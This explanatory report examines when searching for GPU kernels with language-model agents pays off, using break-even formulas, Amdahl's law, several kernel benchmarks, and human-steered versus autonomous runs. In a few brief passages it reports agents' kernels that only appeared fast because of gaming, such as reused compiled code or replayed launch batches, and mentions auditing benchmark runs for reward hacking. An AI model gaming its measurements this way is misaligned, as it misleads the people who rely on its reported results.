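If a search costs $20, a GPU costs $2 an hour, and the speedup is 1.81, the average that METR's KernelAgent reached, the search pays for itself once the faster kernel has done work that would have taken the original about 22 hours. The table uses the same prices with different speedups.

| Speedup | Running time saved | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 210 hours |
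| 1.2 | 16.7% | 60 hours |
| 1.81 | 44.8% | 22 hours |
| 5 | 80% | 12.5 hours |
| 50 | 98% | 10.2 hours |

Very large speedups hardly change the break-even point, since even a kernel that took no time at all would need 10 hours to repay $20. The same reasoning applies to a search that is already under way. If further attempts cost $\Delta C$ and raise the speedup from $s_1$ to $s_2$, they break even after

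$$H = \frac{\Delta C}{g\,(1/s_1 - 1/s_2)}$$

AdaExplore's average speedup on Level 2 rose from 3.11 after 100 attempts to about 3.27 after 200. If the extra 100 attempts cost $20, they would pay off only for a kernel that originally ran for at least about 640 hours.

Calculating the break-even point from an average speedup makes it look too early. If half of the kernels gained nothing and the other half ran 3.28 times as fast, the geometric mean speedup would still be 1.81, but the average time saved would be 35% rather than 45%. The break-even point would then be 29 hours, close to METR's estimate of 27.

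Nobody knows how large the speedup will be until the search has run. In *KernelBrain*'s tests, the results ranged from 6.72 times PyTorch's speed on a grouped convolution, which its developers used in a production model, to between 0.76 and 0.94 times PyTorch's speed on a matrix multiplication followed by two light operations. The time saved by successful searches therefore also has to make up for the computation spent on unsuccessful ones.

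The cost $C$ includes more than model calls. *KernelOPT* (2026) used about 1,100 hours on H200 GPUs and 115 million tokens for its full evaluation. At $2 an hour, the GPU time comes to about $2,200. People may also have to check the results. The developer of an independent benchmark, also called KernelBench, asked for $15,000 on the funding site Manifund to run it for six months. A third of that was for the developer's time, most of which goes into auditing each run for reward hacking.

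The search breaks even sooner when many GPUs run the same kernel. A break-even point of 200 GPU-hours takes more than eight days to reach on one GPU and 12 minutes on a thousand.

### The kernel's share of the program

A kernel is usually only part of a program. If it takes a share $f$ of the running time, speeding it up by $s$ saves $f(1-1/s)$ of the total. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 10% of the time saves 5%. In hours of the whole program, the break-even point is

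$$H = \frac{C}{g\,f\,(1-1/s)}$$

With the same prices as before, that is 200 hours. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 10% and break even after 100.

In September 2026, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal measured $f$ for real models in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* They profiled seven workloads on A100 GPUs and sorted the kernels by name. One group holds matrix multiplications, attention and convolutions from libraries that experts have tuned for years. Another holds lighter operations, such as normalisations and table lookups, that a generated kernel might plausibly improve. The rest mostly copy and rearrange data.

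| Workload | Expert-tuned kernels | Kernels open to improvement | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, answering | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, answering | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 image network, answering | 36.8% | 46.1% | none given |
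| ResNet-50 image network, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | none given |
| Recommender, answering | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The savings for the language models are probably too high. All the figures in the last column match the 42% success rate and 1.55 median speedup that the researchers measured on recommender kernels. On KernelBench's single operations, where they compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines, GPT-5.6 produced verified speedups on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235. With those figures, the saving on language models is between 0.7% and 1.3%, which agrees with the researchers' summary of roughly 1%.

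If the improvable time is spread over ten kernels and each needs a $20 search, the searches cost $200 in total. For the smaller language model, a saving of 1.25% would repay that after 8,000 GPU-hours, or 11 months on one card. The recommender's saving of 8.6% would repay it in seven weeks.

Some kernels can't be made faster. In the training run, 18% of the time went to the optimiser step, which updates the network's weights. The step has to move 88 billion bytes, which takes about 59 milliseconds at the roughly 1.5 trillion bytes a second an A100 can achieve, and the existing kernel already took 56 milliseconds.

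Recommenders offer more room for speedups because their work is concentrated in a few operations that experts have tuned less. A single table-lookup kernel took 37% of the answering time. Agarwal and colleagues had a model write 12 recommender kernels, and five beat the baseline. The best was 6.9 times as fast because it looked up eight tables in one pass and wrote the joined result directly, while PyTorch's separate kernels do eight lookups and then copy the results together.

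Search can sometimes improve expert-tuned kernels, contrary to the assumption behind the limits on language models. NVIDIA's AVO beat expert attention kernels by a few per cent. If search made the expert-tuned kernels, which take 80% of the time, run 5% faster, it would save 3.8% of the total, more than the estimate for all the lighter kernels together. But most of that 80% goes to large matrix multiplications, and AVO's gain was on attention.

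### Faster kernels inside complete models

A kernel saves time only if the program that needs it can run it. *FastKernels*, first released in May 2026, tests kernels against this requirement. Its 384 tasks come from 47 real architectures, and the baseline for each task is the kernel used in production software. For language models, that software is usually vLLM, an open-source program for serving a model to many users at once. Each candidate has the same interface as the module it replaces, so it can go straight into the complete model.

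The benchmark's developers gave five agents about 130 kernels to optimise on B200 GPUs. Dr. Kernel is the 14-billion-parameter model trained to write Triton. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. KDA and AKO use the same Claude model as Claude Code but add planning and repeated rounds of work. The developers then put each agent's winning kernels into 11 complete models and sent those models real requests.

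Each agent produced one set of kernels for each of two ways of working, which made 110 combinations of kernel set and model. Only 22 ran correctly without changes. Among the faulty kernels whose problem the developers could identify, 86% either conflicted with the compiler or crashed on input shapes that the isolated test had never produced. Others ran but corrupted the output, and in one case an image generator produced only textures.

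The developers removed faulty kernels until a model worked or they ran out of attempts. The table shows the sets in which agents had optimised every kernel separately.

| Agent | Speedup of complete layers, tested alone | Working models, of 11 | Speedup of the working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48 | 7 | 1.15 |
| Claude Code | 4.74 | 6 | 1.09 |
| KDA | 3.05 | 11 | 1.13 |
| Codex | 2.92 | 5 | 0.96 |
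| Dr. Kernel | 0.97 | 9 | 0.98 |

Speedups of three to six times shrank to 15% or less. Amdahl's law explains part of this, and removing faulty kernels explains some of the rest. Gains were largest where the new kernels took up most of the running time, up to 2.2 times on a small object detector. Language model serving stayed within 6% of its speed with the production kernels.

KDA's layers were slower than Claude Code's, but they worked in every model. KDA uses part of its computation for planning and for review by a second model, GPT-5.6. This planning and review made its kernels more useful than extra speed would have.

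Agents also did better when they built on their own work. When the developers switched on all of an agent's kernels together, 26 of 71 winning layers stopped giving correct results, leaving 45, because the agent had tested each layer with the production versions of its parts. When agents instead rewrote each layer on top of their own finished parts, they produced 80 correct winning layers, and AKO's speedup on complete models rose to 1.25, the best in the experiment.

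A generated kernel's speed advantage also lasts only until the library catches up. *FastKernels* compared two releases of vLLM that came out 127 days apart in 2026. The median model gained 3% in throughput on an H200 and 7% on a B200, but one large open model ran 2.8 times as fast on the B200. If a new release catches up with a generated kernel after four months, the kernel has had about 3,000 hours on each GPU to save as much compute as its search used.

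### Expert kernels as the baseline

Expert kernels for the most common operations are free to download, so a search is worthwhile only if it beats them. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents with experts on 26 such tasks, including attention, mixture of experts and quantisation. Each agent had up to 350 turns per task to write, compile, profile and submit Triton code. In a second run, it also received a written explanation of the expert's algorithm, data movement and hardware use, but not the expert's code.

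The scores are geometric mean speedups over a common baseline, the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task. A task without a correct kernel counts as a speedup of 0.5.

| Model | Without the expert's design | With the expert's design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
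| Expert kernels | 2.33 | 2.33 |

PyTorch scores 0.056 on this scale, so even Fable 5's first correct kernels were about 18 times as fast as PyTorch. Without guidance, Opus 4.8's kernels ran about 25 times as fast as PyTorch but at only 59% of the experts' speed. Its tokens cost $632 for the 26 tasks, or about $24 each, not counting GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, such a search breaks even once its kernel has replaced 13 hours of PyTorch runtime, but it never breaks even against the expert kernel, which is faster.

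GPT-6 Astra beat the expert kernels by 15% without any guidance. If its searches also cost $24 each, they would break even against the expert kernels after about 93 hours of kernel running time. Part of the lead may come from specialisation, because the agents could write a separate kernel for each listed input shape, while the expert kernel had to handle them all.

The cost of $24 per kernel appears typical for this way of working. In *FastKernels*, Claude Code used about 33 million tokens per kernel, 97% of them earlier text that the model reread at a discounted price. That comes to about $26 at Opus 4.8 prices.

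The explanations helped most where the expert's idea was hard to discover. One task is a step of Muon, a method for training neural networks. The step updates a wide matrix five times, and a direct implementation needs two multiplications with the full matrix per update, ten in all. The expert's design combines several updates in smaller square matrices and returns to the full matrix only when necessary, which cuts the large multiplications to four.

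Scoring a kernel against the hardware's limit, a common safeguard against weak baselines, also fails on this task. Li, Jiang and colleagues calculated the minimum time for the Muon step assuming the direct method, and some kernels were faster.

The independent KernelBench described on Manifund measures kernels mainly against hardware limits. Its Hard track consists of six single operations on three kinds of GPU, including the H100 and B200. In another track, for fully fused programs, Claude Fable 5 wrote a kernel that does the whole task in a single launch and runs 18.7 times as fast as the reference. The board also records output tokens so readers can compare costs. At $25 per million output tokens, the price for Opus 4.8, a kernel that took 800,000 tokens cost $20 and one that took 100,000 cost $2.50. For the same speedup, the first kernel's break-even point is eight times as high.

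### Kernels that span several GPUs

Large models run on many GPUs at once, and moving data between them can take more than 20% of the time needed to produce an answer. By Amdahl's law, removing a 20% share would make the program 1.25 times as fast. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tested whether language models can reduce the time spent moving data. Each of its 87 problems is a working program in PyTorch and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The model has to replace it with a CUDA kernel that moves the data directly.

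The baselines are easy to beat because most run far below what the hardware allows. The obstacle was correctness. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 28 problems with one answer per problem, and 22 of its kernels beat the baseline. With three answers per problem, it solved 36 and beat the baseline on 27. Weaker models often wrote code that didn't compile, while stronger ones wrote kernels that ran but mixed up which GPU held which data or the order in which the GPUs should communicate.

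Gemini 3 Pro solved 24 problems with one answer, 30 with three, and 35 when it could compile, test and revise its code. The gains from feedback came from fixing syntax errors, shape errors and simple crashes, and they stopped after about 20 steps. A longer search with this model would therefore have used more computation without increasing the savings.

When the models succeeded, the speedup could be large. One generated kernel multiplies matrices while collecting the results from all GPUs, and takes 88 microseconds where the baseline takes 321. The hardware limit is about 5 microseconds. Models also wrote fast kernels for operations that had no optimised public version to compete with, such as a filtering step in NVIDIA's software for reinforcement learning.

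### How much people steered the winners

In early 2026, the developers of FlashInfer ran a kernel contest at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. Teams had 13 weeks to produce up to five kernels for the B200 that beat the library's own. The 245 submissions were either full-agent, meaning the agent made all the decisions, or agent-assisted, meaning a person could direct it.

*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Washington's entries. The team took first place in the full-agent mode on kernels for gated delta networks, an alternative to standard attention that needs less computation, and second place on the same kernels in the agent-assisted mode. Nobody on the team wrote or edited kernel code. In the assisted mode, they mostly gave the agent one-sentence suggestions, such as to use Tensor Cores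 or look at a particular profiler reading. The two modes were ranked separately, so the placings don't show which mode produced the faster kernel.

Shui, Ma and colleagues at Baidu (2026) compare the two directly in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* and report speedups over FlashInfer's kernels on the contest's workloads.

| Kernel | Autonomous search | Steered by people |
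|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| Sparse attention, choosing the tokens | 3.81 | 18.05 |
| Sparse attention, the calculation | 14.54 | 29.68 |
| Gated delta network, whole prompt | 1.03 | 13.70 |
| Gated delta network, one token at a time | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Steering took a good deal of work here, as the team built the testing system, collected reference kernels, switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stopped, and decided which versions to keep. The autonomous kernels came from a different program, an evolutionary search that ran for 10 to 40 rounds per kernel, so the gap also reflects the difference in programs and perhaps in the amount of computation. The University of Washington's first place shows that a general coding agent can do well without direction. The AKO team, which also competed, reported that search-based methods did far worse in the contest than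 coding agents working directly on the kernels.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous search from June 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.8, equipped with a profiler, documentation and a store of lessons, tried to match FlashAttention-3 on an H200. After 62 hours and $660, the best kernel ran at half of FlashAttention-3's speed. Nearly all the progress came in the first 35 steps. The other 98 produced only noise, including one "improvement" that was identical code that happened to get a faster timing.

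In the same month the group used KernelSeek, a coding agent that a person steered with short messages. After 40 messages, 17 of them questions, it reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same tests. For example, when the person asked which settings were pulling down the average, the agent found that several still ran on a slow fallback at 1% of the target speed. Fixing those raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. The comparison uses one run of each system, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel. Still, the person supplied no code, and the agent could at any time have made the measurements that led to the largest gains.

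The break-even point also depends heavily on the baseline. On the B200, KernelSeek's kernel was 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, but only 1.07 times as fast as the best existing kernel for each test, which was often NVIDIA's own. These speedups cut running time by 32% and 6.5% respectively, so measuring against FlashAttention-4 would put the break-even point about five times too early.

### A separate kernel for each shape

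Databricks has reported larger gains from making kernels less general. A library kernel must handle every input shape, but a given model uses some shapes much more often than others. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin describe a system that writes kernels for the shapes a model uses. According to the company, its kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B, an open language model, are 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM.

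The one kernel Databricks describes in detail sped up less. It updates the memory of a gated delta network, and its best versions were 1.5 times as fast for single requests and 1.6 times as fast for batches of four. Each result holds only for its own input shape. Databricks gives no figure for the whole model, so these speedups can't be compared with the end-to-end results in *FastKernels*.

Specialisation changes both sides of the break-even formula. Suppose one general kernel runs for 1,000 hours, split equally among five shapes. Searching for a separate kernel for each shape takes five times as much compute as one search, and each kernel has only 200 hours of use over which to recover the compute used by its search. Specialised kernels are therefore most worthwhile when a few shapes account for nearly all the traffic.

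Li, Khudia and Jin also found that checking candidates took more time than writing them. Their system could write many drafts in parallel, but it had to check each one on a real GPU, in isolation and more than once. One kernel looked fast because it reused code compiled for an earlier attempt. Another looked fast because it replayed a recorded batch of launches as one unit, while the baseline launched each piece separately. A cheaper language model would do little to reduce the cost of such a search, because checking limits its speed.

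### When engineers are the better buy

The money spent on a search could instead pay people to optimize the same kernel. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing the two by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent's improvement equals what people would achieve for the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The comparison assumes that the agent does well at first and then runs out of ideas sooner than people do.

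METR estimated the cost of further speed gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Based on interviews with two of them and estimates by a language model, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

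METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. It reran the claimed improvements many times, because chance alone makes some runs look faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were zero. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

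The horizon depends heavily on the estimate for human work.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even below the horizon, spending the whole budget on the agent can waste money. Suppose an agent's gain after $x$ dollars is $0.3\log_2(1+x/100)$ per cent, and people gain 1% per $2,500. Spending about $4,000 on either gives the same gain. But after about $980, another dollar spent on the agent gains less than a dollar spent on people. By then the agent has gained 1.03%, which would have cost about $2,580 in human work. The best plan is to stop the agent there, which saves about $1,600, and pay people for any further gains.

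### From training speed to kernels

Kernel search resembles the speedrun in that a program measures the result and noise can be mistaken for progress. But a kernel test usually takes seconds on one GPU, while each speedrun test occupies eight GPUs for over a minute. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most speedrun runs. The same budget therefore allows many more kernel attempts, which should lengthen the horizon.

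The starting point matters more. METR began with a program that people had been improving for two years, while most KernelBench tasks begin with ordinary PyTorch code that has no special kernel. A $20 search costs as much as eight minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, which is too little time to write a fused kernel. For unoptimised code, the agent is clearly the better buy at small budgets. On attention, where experts have worked for years, the $660 autonomous run produced a kernel far slower than one that anyone can download, so the agent's horizon there is zero.

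METR also warns that the method works best when progress is smooth. Kernels tend to improve in jumps, as AVO's did between long flat stretches, so the horizon estimated from one run can be almost anything. Nobody has measured how much human effort it takes to speed up kernels, and a few interviews would not settle it, because the effort needed for a further 1% must differ greatly between a neglected operation and matrix multiplication.

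The July figures are probably too low for the newest models. On *D2K-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon in METR's test, scored 1.38 without guidance, compared with 2.68 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that beats the experts' finished kernels may not reach a horizon on those tasks within the budgets tested.

METR measured agents working alone, and expects people who use agents well to do better than either people or agents alone. KernelSeek gives a rough idea of what that human guidance costs. If each of its 40 messages took a person five minutes, the guidance cost about $500 at the wage METR used, less than the $660 that the autonomous agent spent to reach half the target speed. The $500 excludes the model's tokens, and Oliaro and colleagues could not recover how many the guided sessions used.
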